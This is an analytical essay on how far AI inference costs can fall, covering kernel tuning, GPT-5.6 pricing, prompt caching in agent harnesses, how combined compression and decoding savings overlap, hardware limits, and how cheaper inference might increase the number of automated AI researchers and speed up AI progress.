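If a well-run rack has work only 60 percent of the time, it delivers about 37 percent of its ideal output. The possible gain is then 2.7-fold, up from 1.6-fold for a rack that always has work. An operator can fill the idle time with work that has no deadline. Automated researchers could do much of their work then, so a lab that runs them should leave its racks idle less than a company that serves the public.

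### Gains on unchanged chips

Repeating the same task on the same hardware shows how quickly software improves. Shan and colleagues tracked DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance on Nvidia's B200 for six weeks after the model's release in April 2026. At 50 tokens a second per user, output rose about 1.7-fold, from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt.

SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput on AMD's MI355X rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip in 26 days, a 110-fold gain. The barely usable first version ran many steps through slow general-purpose code and stored the weights in 8 bits instead of the model's native 4. The gain could be this large only because the chips started at less than 1 percent of what they could do.

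Mature systems have improved less, but still considerably. Nvidia reports that in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, its GB300 racks ran DeepSeek-R1 up to 2.7 times faster in April 2026 than six months earlier. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a further speedup of up to 1.6 times by September. The two figures may come from different tests, so multiplying them could overstate the total. Some of these gains may also come from methods such as speculative decoding, which reduce the work itself and are not subject to the 100 percent ceiling.

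Each new model design needs new kernels, so some of this waste returns with every release. That may be one reason the cost of a new ability falls fastest at first.

### GPT-5.6 and the price of Luna

AI models now do some of this tuning themselves. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (29 July 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve its own servers. Sol rewrote the production kernels, which, together with other kernel work, cut the total cost of serving by 20 percent. It also ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model for speculative decoding and supervised its training, which made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. OpenAI says better load balancing also "dramatically" reduced costs, but gives no number.

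A 20 percent cut in cost means the same chips produce 1.25 times as much output. A server that started at 65 percent of its peak arithmetic speed would reach 81 percent after one such gain. A second would require more than 100 percent, so further gains would have to come from removing unnecessary calculations, which Sol also did.

The next day, OpenAI cut the prices of two of the three GPT-5.6 models. A post on its community forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, lists the changes in dollars per million tokens:

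| | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 5.00, unchanged | 0.50, unchanged | 30.00, unchanged |
| Terra | 2.50 to 2.00 | 0.25 to 0.20 | 15.00 to 12.00 |
| Luna | 1.00 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.02 | 6.00 to 1.20 |

Together, the two measured gains amount to at most a factor of 1.44, but Luna became five times cheaper, so something else must account for the remaining factor of 3.5. If that was load balancing alone, OpenAI's chips must previously have spent more than 70 percent of their time idle or on useless work. Better kernels and load balancing should also have made Sol and Terra cheaper to run, but Sol's price did not change and Terra's fell by only 20 percent.

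OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the lower prices to efficiency, but competition probably explains much of Luna's price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* says the cut came only three weeks after launch, as pressure from cheap Chinese models grew. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* says Google had released two cheaper models just over a week before the cut, and that falling prices can reduce the companies' margins. Luna may have started with a high margin, or OpenAI may now accept a very low one.

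OpenAI may also have made technical gains that it has not described. In June, The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported that engineers had more than halved the cost of running existing models with undisclosed techniques, which they had applied to ChatGPT for visitors without an account. If similar gains halved the cost of serving Luna, a factor of about 1.7 would still be unexplained.

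Cheaper hardware is another possible explanation for the price cut. Friar (2026) writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that OpenAI sends work to whichever chips do it most economically. OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, probably played little part, since the company published the chip's first measured results almost four weeks after the cut. Without figures for Luna's costs or margin, the price cut is poor evidence that serving became five times cheaper.

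### What an agent harness can save

An agent calls its model many times during a task, and each request contains the whole history so far. Prompt caching stores the KV cache between requests, so the server has to process only the new text. A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so the server can reuse the cache only up to the first difference between requests. If one word near the start changes, the server has to process everything after it again.

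OpenAI's harness therefore only adds to the end of the history and never edits earlier text. It lists the tools in a fixed order and keeps changeable settings out of their descriptions. Anthropic takes a similar approach with its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison (2026) quotes an engineer on Claude Code who says the team built its whole harness around prompt caching and treats a low hit rate as an incident.

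Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, makes 30 requests, and adds 2,000 tokens after each one. The requests contain 1.47 million input tokens in total, but only 78,000 of them are new. At Sol's prices, the input costs $7.35 without caching and $1.09 with it.

A harness can also keep text out of the history. OpenAI's harness loads the descriptions of many tools only when the model needs them. Removing 10,000 tokens of descriptions from the example would save another 20 cents. The harness also limits each tool's output to 10,000 tokens unless the model requests more. If a 50,000-token log enters the history at the sixth request, it adds 85 cents to the task, because every later request includes it. With the limit, it adds 17 cents, provided the agent doesn't need the rest of the log.

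### How well caching works in practice

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of their own research group using Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cache supplied 95.7 percent of input tokens. That share was 97.5 percent when the agent continued after a tool result, but 84.4 percent after a new message from the user, because the cache often expired while the user was away.

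Of the tokens that the servers did process, 81 percent were repeats, so a perfect cache would cut the number of processed input tokens about fivefold. But it would cut the bill for the recorded tokens by only 20 percent, from about $43,600 to about $35,100 at Sol's prices. Without caching, those tokens would cost about $280,000, so these agents have already made most of the possible saving.

In the Copilot data, Liu and colleagues found an average cache hit rate of 90 percent while the agent worked on one request, 55 percent when the user sent the next one, and 8 percent if the user or the system had also switched models. After a pause of less than two minutes, the server typically still had at least 95 percent of the text in its cache, but after more than ten minutes it had almost none. Keeping caches longer would avoid this loss but take up memory. *CacheWise* (2026) instead predicts which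 caches an agent will soon need again, and in tests it finished coding sessions up to 3.5 times faster.

Condensing a long history also breaks the cache, but it can still save money. If a harness shortens a history from 200,000 tokens to 60,000, the next request costs 20 cents more at Sol's prices because the server has to process the shortened text from scratch. Each request after that costs 7 cents less, so the change pays for itself after three more, not counting the cost of writing the summary.

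A poor match between an agent and a provider can waste far more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran the same job on DeepSeek V4 Flash with two agents through the same provider. At list prices, each run cost $0.08 with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The cache supplied 92 to 98 percent of pi's input but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's, possibly because the provider's software translated Claude Code's requests into another format. If the cache had supplied as large a share of Claude Code's input as it did of pi's, the Claude Code run would have cost $0.20. A lab that runs its own agents on its own servers can avoid such a mismatch.

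Failed tool calls may now be a larger source of waste than missed caches. In the Copilot data, 9 percent of user requests led to repeated failures and retries, and the typical such request took 36 model calls. If the average is also close to 36, these requests accounted for about 40 percent of all calls. More reliable tools would prevent only some of these calls, since hard tasks involve more trial and error even when every tool works.

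## Do the separate savings multiply?

A lab that makes its tools more reliable and its kernels faster saves money in two different ways, so it seems natural to multiply the two factors. *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM*, a blog post from November 2025, does this for the next three years:

2 (memory chips) × 1.25 (processors) × 2.5 (specialized chips and clusters) × 4 (models and algorithms) × 4 (agent software) = 100

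The post's five factors multiply to 2,000 for the longer and more parallel agent work it forecasts by then. The post avoids some double counting by including serving software in the hardware factors and by giving faster processors a factor of only 1.25 on today's work, because memory is usually the bottleneck. But faster memory chips, sparse attention and better management of an agent's context all shorten the time spent reading the KV cache, and once those reads are short, shortening them again saves little. The baseline was also an 8-bit model, and the largest open models have since moved to 4 bits.

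Two savings multiply in full when they act on different terms of the cost formula, tokens × chip time per token × price of chip time. If kernels become 1.2 times faster and a task needs half the tokens, the task costs 2.4 times less. Some savings are even greater. The amount of cache data an agent reads is roughly the number of tokens it writes times the length of its context, so halving both cuts the reading to a quarter. Most other pairs save less than the product of their separate savings.

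### Compressing the same weights twice

Pruning and quantization both remove information from the weights. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, tested what happens when a model uses both. They trained models of 30 to 200 million parameters in compressed form and fitted

loss = A / (N · ρ)^α + B / D^β + E

As in Kumar and colleagues' formula, N · ρ is the effective number of parameters. The capacity ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on how accurately the number format can copy random Gaussian numbers:

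ρ = L · [tanh(F · b)]^C, where b = log(error) / log(¼)

L, F and C are fitted constants. Since each extra bit cuts the smallest possible error to a quarter, b is the number of bits a perfect format would need for the same error.

When a model combined two kinds of compression, its capacity was close to the product of its capacities with each kind alone. The difference was about 0.01, but larger at 2 bits. This relationship also held when the researchers compressed the activations.

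Suppose 4-bit weights keep 90 percent of a model's capacity and setting half the weights to zero keeps 70 percent. Together they keep 63 percent. Storage falls eightfold compared with 16-bit weights, ignoring the map of where the zeros are. But the model needs 1.6 times as many parameters to make up for the lost capacity, so the real saving is fivefold, which is the product of the two methods' real savings, 3.6 and 1.4. The savings from these methods can therefore be multiplied, provided each factor already accounts for the extra parameters, which headline factors usually leave out.

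These models were very small, and they could adapt to the compression throughout training. The study did not test distillation. Rounding a finished model seems to do more harm when the model is already small, as in the tests by Lifar and colleagues. Their two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason. Still, a developer who has replaced a large model with a small one can't count on also getting the saving that quantization gives on the large model.

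### When another bottleneck takes over

Quantization and speculative decoding both reduce the time a server spends reading weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, combined them on Llama 3 models, serving one user at a time. Their speed-up formula is

speed-up = tokens per pass / (drafting time + checking time)

with both times measured in ordinary decoding steps. On an A100 GPU, checking 60 guesses with the 8-billion-parameter model took less than 1.2 steps at 16 bits but 1.8 steps at 4 bits. The 4-bit model reads its weights much faster, so the extra arithmetic is no longer hidden behind the reading. Quantization hardly changed the number of accepted guesses. The combined speed-up was therefore at most about two-thirds of the product of the separate ones.

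Longer drafts made this worse. The table shows how much several drafting methods sped up the 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model. EAGLE-2 is a version of EAGLE that drafts a tree of alternatives.

| Drafting method | Tokens per pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-2, 24 guesses | 3.25 | 2.10 |
| EAGLE-2, 32 guesses | 3.57 | 2.12 |
| EAGLE-2, 48 guesses | 3.81 | 1.80 |
| Small 4-bit Llama, 7 guesses | 5.09 | 2.31 |
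| EAGLE-2 drafting for the small Llama | 5.28 | 2.78 |

In the last row, the small model checks EAGLE-2's tree and passes a single sequence of guessed tokens to the large model, so the large model has few tokens to check. A design that suits both methods can therefore recover part of the loss.

Larger batches shrink the combined gain further. *QSpec* (2024) uses the same 4-bit weights for drafting and checking, but drafts with 4-bit activations. On a model with 3 billion parameters, this was 1.33 times faster than ordinary decoding with only the weights in 4 bits at a batch size of 8, and 1.24 times faster at 32. However, that baseline was slower than the 16-bit original in every test, so the gain over the original was smaller. The full combination was 16 percent faster than the original on school mathematics with a batch of 8, and no faster on one set of chats with a batch of 32.

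Combining methods can slow a model down if the software handles the combination badly. *Lossless but Not Free (2026)* reports that speculative decoding ran up to 1.61 times as fast as ordinary decoding on consumer hardware, but three plausible set-ups ran slower. One cause was software for quantized models that checked guesses one at a time when a batch held fewer than eight, which removed the benefit of drafting them.

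Drafting also conflicts with sparsity at small batch sizes. If the five tokens in a pass were routed to experts independently, a server running Kimi K2 for one user would read 4.8 times as many expert weights as it would for one token, but produce only 3.4 tokens. It would therefore read more expert weights per token than without drafting.

In large batches with long contexts, the savings from cache compression and speculative decoding also don't fully multiply. For Kimi K2.6 at 128,000 tokens on an ideal rack, writing 1,000 tokens takes 7.8 milliseconds of cache reads and 3.1 of arithmetic per request. Storing the cache in half as many bits makes decoding twice as fast. Speculative decoding that guesses one extra token per pass, with 80 percent of guesses accepted, makes it 1.8 times as fast. Together they make it 2.3 times as fast, not 3.6, because the arithmetic then takes longer than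 the reads.

### An estimate of the combined headroom

The estimate below is this reference's own calculation, not a published result. The baseline is Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights on one GB200 rack, using speculative decoding with one guess per pass and the hardware efficiencies that Epoch AI measured. In the short case, each request has 8,000 new input tokens, and the rack serves 10,000 requests at once. In the long case, each request comes from an agent with 128,000 tokens of context, of which 5,000 are new and the rest are already cached, and the rack serves 2,900 requests at once. The model writes 1,000 tokens per request in both cases. The table gives milliseconds of rack time per request.

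| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the weights | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Attention arithmetic | 0.80 | 14.5 |
| Total arithmetic | 2.05 | 15.3 |
| Reading memory, at the same time | 1.1 | 15.0 |

Arithmetic is the bottleneck in both cases, though only just in the long one. The fixed delay per pass would add at most 14 percent. The next table lists the remaining factor for each method, first on its own and then as counted in the total.

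| Method | Factor alone | Factor counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters | 1.5–5 | 1.5–5, weights only | Guessed |
| Cheaper attention, short context | 4–6 | 4–6, attention only | Measured designs |
| Cheaper attention, long context | 4–100 | 4–100, attention only | Measured designs |
| Fewer bits per weight | 1.5–3.4 | 1 | Measured in small models |
| Better drafting | 1.2–2.2 | 1 | Low measured, high bounded |
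| Fewer tokens | 1.3–4 | 1–3 | Guessed |
| Better serving software | 1.2–1.5 | 1.2–1.5 | Low measured, high bounded |

The range for active parameters covers distillation, better training and sparser networks together, because they are all ways to get the same ability with less arithmetic. Inkling-Small's 3.4-fold saving over Inkling falls within that range, but Inkling was weak for its size.

The low factor for attention is for hybrid models that keep full attention in a quarter of their layers. The high factors are rough values for a design like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which each layer uses at most 640 entries, however long the text is. Developers have released models with both designs, but nobody has measured how much ability Kimi K2.6 would lose by switching to either one.

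Fewer bits and better drafts add no savings in this calculation because they reduce memory traffic, not computation. The GB200 has no circuits for numbers smaller than 4 bits, so using fewer bits than that doesn't speed up its arithmetic. The factor for tokens is lower than it would be alone because the calculation assumes that smaller models write 1.3 times as many tokens to reach the same answers.

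Let W be the time for multiplying by the weights and A the time for attention. If m, a, t and s are the factors for active parameters, attention, tokens and software, then

total saving = (W + A) / (W/m + A/a) × t × s

For the high end of the short case, this gives 2.05 / (1.25/5 + 0.80/6) × 3 × 1.5, or about 24.

| Total saving | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the factors alone | 17 to 1,300 | 17 to 22,000 |
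| After overlaps | 2.4 to 24 | 4.4 to 220 |
| After overlaps, if attention is already cheap | 1.7 to 16 | 1.7 to 14 |

The last row starts from a model that has Kimi K2.6's active parameters but already uses the cheapest attention in the table. Context length hardly matters for such a model, because most of the remaining cost is in the weights. If the leading closed models already use this kind of attention, this row is the better guide to how much further their costs can fall.

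In the long case, the attention factor matters most by far. Lowering it from 100 to 4, with the other factors at their high values, reduces the total saving from 220-fold to 18-fold. Lowering only the token factor reduces it to 74-fold, and lowering only the active-parameter factor reduces it to about 100-fold. In the short case, the token factor matters most. With no saving in tokens, the total falls from 24-fold to 8-fold, compared with 9.5-fold if the saving in active parameters is only 1.5-fold.

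Both of those factors are guesses, so the high ends of the ranges are much less certain than the low ones. The total also depends on the kind of task. The savings could be larger than in either case for a mathematics question with a few lines of input and a long chain of reasoning, since most of the tokens are reasoning that the model might not need to write.

### What better hardware adds

Cheaper hardware lowers the price per operation, and this saving multiplies with the others as long as arithmetic remains the bottleneck. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues used, 1.43-fold a year, three years would multiply the savings by 2.9. Memory bandwidth per GPU rises roughly two- to threefold with each generation, according to *SemiAnalysis' InferenceX Articles*, but the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved. Faster chips alone will therefore not remove the fixed delay in each pass.

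A new chip rarely improves everything at once. In Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth. The GB300 could make the short case in the estimate up to 1.5 times faster, but the long case only about 2 percent faster, because reading memory would still take 15.0 milliseconds. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore rates chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic speed.

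Measured costs show how much the links between chips can matter. According to SemiAnalysis, running recent Kimi models at 69 tokens a second per user costs $1.48 per million tokens on the older H200 and $2.06 on the newer B300. In a separate comparison with the H200, the firm puts the cost on a GB200 rack at only $0.06 per million tokens at almost the same speed. The rack's chips are not 25 times better than an H200, so much of the gap probably comes from fast links that let 72 chips share one large batch, and from better-tuned software.

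NVIDIA advertises even larger gains, including up to 30 times more output per megawatt from its Vera Rubin racks than from GB300 racks. That figure applies at 160 tokens a second per user, a speed at which older racks can serve few users at once. It also covers the whole system, so multiplying it by separate factors for batching and serving software would count some savings twice.

Chips designed for particular jobs could lower costs further. Nvidia's Rubin CPX is designed for prefill, which needs little memory bandwidth, so the chip can do without the most expensive memory. A chip with fast ternary arithmetic would help less than its speed suggests. If it did the arithmetic four times as fast but the model needed 2.3 times as many weights, the cost would fall by a factor of about 1.35 in the short case and barely change in the long case.

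A chip built for one model could have the weights fixed in its circuits and never read them from memory. This would make answers much faster for a single user, but it would save little money on a full rack, where reading the weights already costs almost nothing. The chip also couldn't run a better model later. If the computing power needed for the same ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the chip would have to start out nine times cheaper to run than an ordinary one to match its running cost after two years.

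Shortages can keep the price of chip time up while the technical cost falls. *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM* predicts that high-bandwidth memory and advanced chips will become 1.5 to 2 times more expensive over the three years it covers, which would cancel most or all of the twofold gain it expects from better memory. The SuperDataScience podcast reports that spot rents for older chips rose by around 30 percent because customers couldn't get new ones. It attributes the shortage to limited capacity for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from large models to rise if demand keeps growing faster than supply. A lab that rents its chips could then pay as much per task as before, despite more efficient models, while one that already owns its chips would still get more work out of each.

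## How many more automated researchers would cheaper inference allow?

A lab that owns its chips can use all the compute it saves on inference to run more automated researchers. It is harder to say how much this would speed up research, because progress rarely increases as much as the workforce does.

### From tokens to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run:

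workers = tokens the lab can produce in a day / tokens one worker needs for a day's work

Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens OpenAI produced each day in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference, which could do roughly 10²⁵ operations a day at a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent. If GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce about 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used usage data and gave a similar result. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, and with a quarter more added for other software that uses the model, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

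The number of tokens in a day's work is more uncertain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, but a token of human thought may not be equivalent to a GPT-5 token. Epoch AI therefore also used software tasks from METR, which tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour.

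| Basis | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Together these gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the lab's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

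The figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with it, because most jobs include some work that GPT-5 could not do at any price.

### The estimate with 2026 figures

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts OpenAI's total computing power at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 386,000 in 2024. The original calculation assumed a total of 1.1 million and that 44 percent of it went to inference. Changing only the total to 1.7 million raises the median from 7 million workers to about 11 million.

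According to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), the length of task that the best models complete half the time also rose, from about 6 hours of human work in 2025 to about 12 hours in 2026. But Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research, so for now the 11 million are capable assistants rather than researchers.

Other estimates differ mostly because they count different things. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million workers for the whole world. It assumes each writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, which is within the range from METR's tasks. Together they would write about 13 trillion tokens a day, fewer than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in their figures for how many tokens the chips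 can produce.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, which limit how many AI chips can be made, to estimate how many chips there will be and how many agents they could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so even the low figure equals the hours of about 140 million people working 40-hour weeks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents on cheap models, though these would be less capable.

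A lab would give only part of its chips to research. In the *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, a leading company uses 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If OpenAI gave 6 percent of its total 2025 computing power to research, the method behind the 11 million figure would give about 1.5 million workers at human speed. By Epoch AI's rough count, the frontier labs have about 10,000 employees in total.

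If the combined estimate for long contexts, a further 1.7- to 14-fold saving, also held for OpenAI's models, the 1.5 million workers would become 2.5 to 21 million. The value of cheaper inference to a lab therefore depends on what it could do with another ten million researchers when it already has more than a million.

### What ten times as many copies would do

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) answers this question with a model of what happens once AI can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. Davidson and Houlden work at Forethought, a research organisation. They measure progress in software doublings, where one doubling means that the same computing power can run twice as many copies of the AI in parallel.

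Better software also makes models more capable and lets them think faster. To put these gains on the same scale, Davidson and Houlden convert them into an equivalent number of copies. If an improvement in ability speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, it counts as one doubling. This lets them treat AI progress as a single loop, in which better software supplies more research labour and more labour produces better software. But the conversion is speculative, and it counts capability gains as extra copies when the number of copies may not have changed.

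In the model, the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^(α·λ) × C^((1−α)·λ) × S^(−β)

L is the amount of research labour, C the computing power for experiments and S the level of software. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments, with a median of 0.5. The exponent λ, with a median of 0.6, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. The last term accounts for improvements becoming harder to find as software gets better.

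Ten times as many copies therefore speed up progress by 10^(0.5 × 0.6) = 10^0.3, or about twofold. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. Their range for the combined exponent, 0.15 to 0.6, implies a speed-up of 1.4-fold to fourfold.

A lab could also keep the same number of researchers and use the freed chips for experiments. Suppose it starts with half its chips running researchers and half running experiments. If the researchers then need only a tenth as many chips, the share for experiments rises from 50 to 95 percent, a 1.9-fold increase. The exponent for experiments is also 0.3 in the equation above, so the speed-up is 1.2-fold. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden apply λ only to labour, which makes the exponent for experiments 0.5 and the speed-up 1.4-fold.

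| Use of a tenfold saving | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many copies | 2.0 |
| The same number of copies, each ten times as fast | 3.2 |
| The same copies, with the freed chips running experiments | 1.2–1.4 |
| Ten times as many copies, and experiments also ten times cheaper | 4.0–6.3 |

The extra experiments add little because the researchers used only half the chips at the start. When researchers and experiments have equal exponents, the best split of chips between them is half and half, however few chips each researcher needs. A lab that starts with this split should therefore use all the freed chips to run more copies of the researchers. A lab that starts with most of its chips running researchers would gain more from moving some to experiments.

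### Why cheap inference could matter a great deal

In this model, speeding up researchers helps more than adding researchers by the same factor, because one researcher who thinks ten times as fast has nobody to coordinate with. Whether a lab can turn a saving into speed depends on where the saving comes from. Running smaller batches makes each copy faster, but that speed is no better value than extra copies at the rate some coding services charge, which is six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. At that rate, a lab with a sixfold saving could run six times as many copies, which would speed up progress 1.7-fold, or make each copy 2.5 times as fast, which would speed it up 1.6-fold.

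Shorter reasoning speeds up each copy without that trade-off. If a task takes a third of the tokens, each copy finishes it in a third of the time and uses no more chip time per hour than before. By the same formula, progress speeds up 1.7-fold, compared with 1.4-fold from three times as many copies. This holds only while the copies spend most of their time generating tokens, because faster reasoning doesn't shorten the wait for a training run to finish.

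Cheaper inference can also make experiments cheaper. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts from the model, and tests of a new model consist almost entirely of inference. If all experiments were of this kind, a tenfold saving would have the effect shown in the last row of the table. Ordinary pretraining involves no generation, so the true effect is between those in the first and last rows.

Efficiency gains also make more research possible. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 to cut the cost of its own servers. The extra capacity can then run more copies of the model to look for further savings.

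### Experiments as a bottleneck

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which would give 900 times as much research labour. The company's computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the chips to run the copies would be extra and free. The interviews therefore show how valuable nearly free inference might be.

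Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more ideas would not help much. The five still differed widely in their estimates of the overall pace of progress.

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 |
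| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 |

The fourth researcher expected the first three years of progress to take less than four months, a tenfold speed-up, before the pace slowed.

The researchers disagreed mostly about how much more a lab could learn from each experiment if unlimited thought went into it. One estimated that eliminating bugs would save 5 percent of the time on experiments, while two others expected it to make them two to five times faster. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5 percent to tenfold. Small experiments are cheap and mostly held up by the time it takes to write the code, so automated researchers could run many more of them. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher cited training on human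 feedback, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-2.

If 900 times the labour speeds up progress 2- to 20-fold, each tenfold increase in labour speeds it up 1.3- to 2.8-fold. The twofold gain in Davidson and Houlden's model is within that range. However, part of the 900-fold increase was in speed, so adding copies alone would probably speed up progress less. The interviewees were also few, came from Forethought's own contacts and probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues.

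Davidson and Houlden's formula also assumes that more thinking can always make up for scarce experiments to some degree. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, warn that Amdahl's law may apply instead. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole goes faster by

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, if 80 percent of the work goes a hundred times faster and the rest stays the same, research as a whole goes 4.8 times faster. Making that 80 percent a thousand times faster raises the overall speedup only to 5.0. Another tenfold fall in the cost of inference would therefore barely speed up a lab whose researchers already spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

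### Limits on working in parallel

There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully share the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard growth models have no such limit, so in them a large enough workforce can make progress at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, carry out and test improvements in several rounds.

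Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling rises with what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard models hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep raising it.

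Two things limit how much AI research gains from more automated researchers. Parts of an experiment have to happen in order, so more chips allow more training runs at once but don't shorten each one. The researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, and copies of one model tend to miss the same things. A lab with a million copies of one excellent researcher may gain less from the last 900,000 than from a few hundred researchers that think differently.

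Automated researchers also have advantages here, because a new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling. Nobody has measured how high the ceiling is. Trammell suggests doing so by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

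If a lab is already at the ceiling, cheaper inference saves it money but doesn't speed up its research. Labs probably wouldn't be at the ceiling at first, because the first systems able to do the whole job may be expensive to run, as Ord's argument about long reasoning suggests. If each needed 100 times as many tokens as today's agents for an hour's work, the number of workers would fall from 1.5 million to 15,000. Cheaper inference would be most valuable at this stage, which is also when costs usually fall fastest.

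### Customers want the same chips

A lab's automated researchers compete with its paying customers for chip time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size at a fixed context length grows 3.4-fold a year. Token use has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If both trends continued, providers would have to cut the chip time for an average token almost threefold every year. That is close to the threefold yearly fall in cost that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models after removing hardware gains, so providers would struggle to keep up with demand if efficiency gains slowed much. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the new tokens come from small models.

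The shortage would affect agents first. Providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens a second, and the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI counted could process that many with a model like Kimi K2.6 at short and medium context lengths. At Meta, the average employee uses the equivalent of about 1 million output tokens a day, while Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as these companies' staff, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the Nvidia chips could generate only 500 million a second. Anthropic has already reduced how much customers can use at peak hours.

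Labs can also run more automated researchers by adding chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. After that, their growth will depend on how many chips the industry makes, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

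Capacity growing 3.4-fold a year would increase 39-fold in three years. In the combined estimate, all remaining efficiency gains total at most 16-fold for a model whose attention is already efficient. New chips could therefore add more automated researchers than cheaper inference would, though chips are expensive, while an efficiency gain costs little once found.

### Would limited headroom stop the feedback loop?

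Davidson and Houlden define r as the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The loop between software and research labour speeds up progress if r is above 1, but progress slows if r is below 1. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Counting only savings in the cost of running models, such as those from distillation, quantization and better caching, they put r at about 1 to 2, so these savings alone could start an acceleration.

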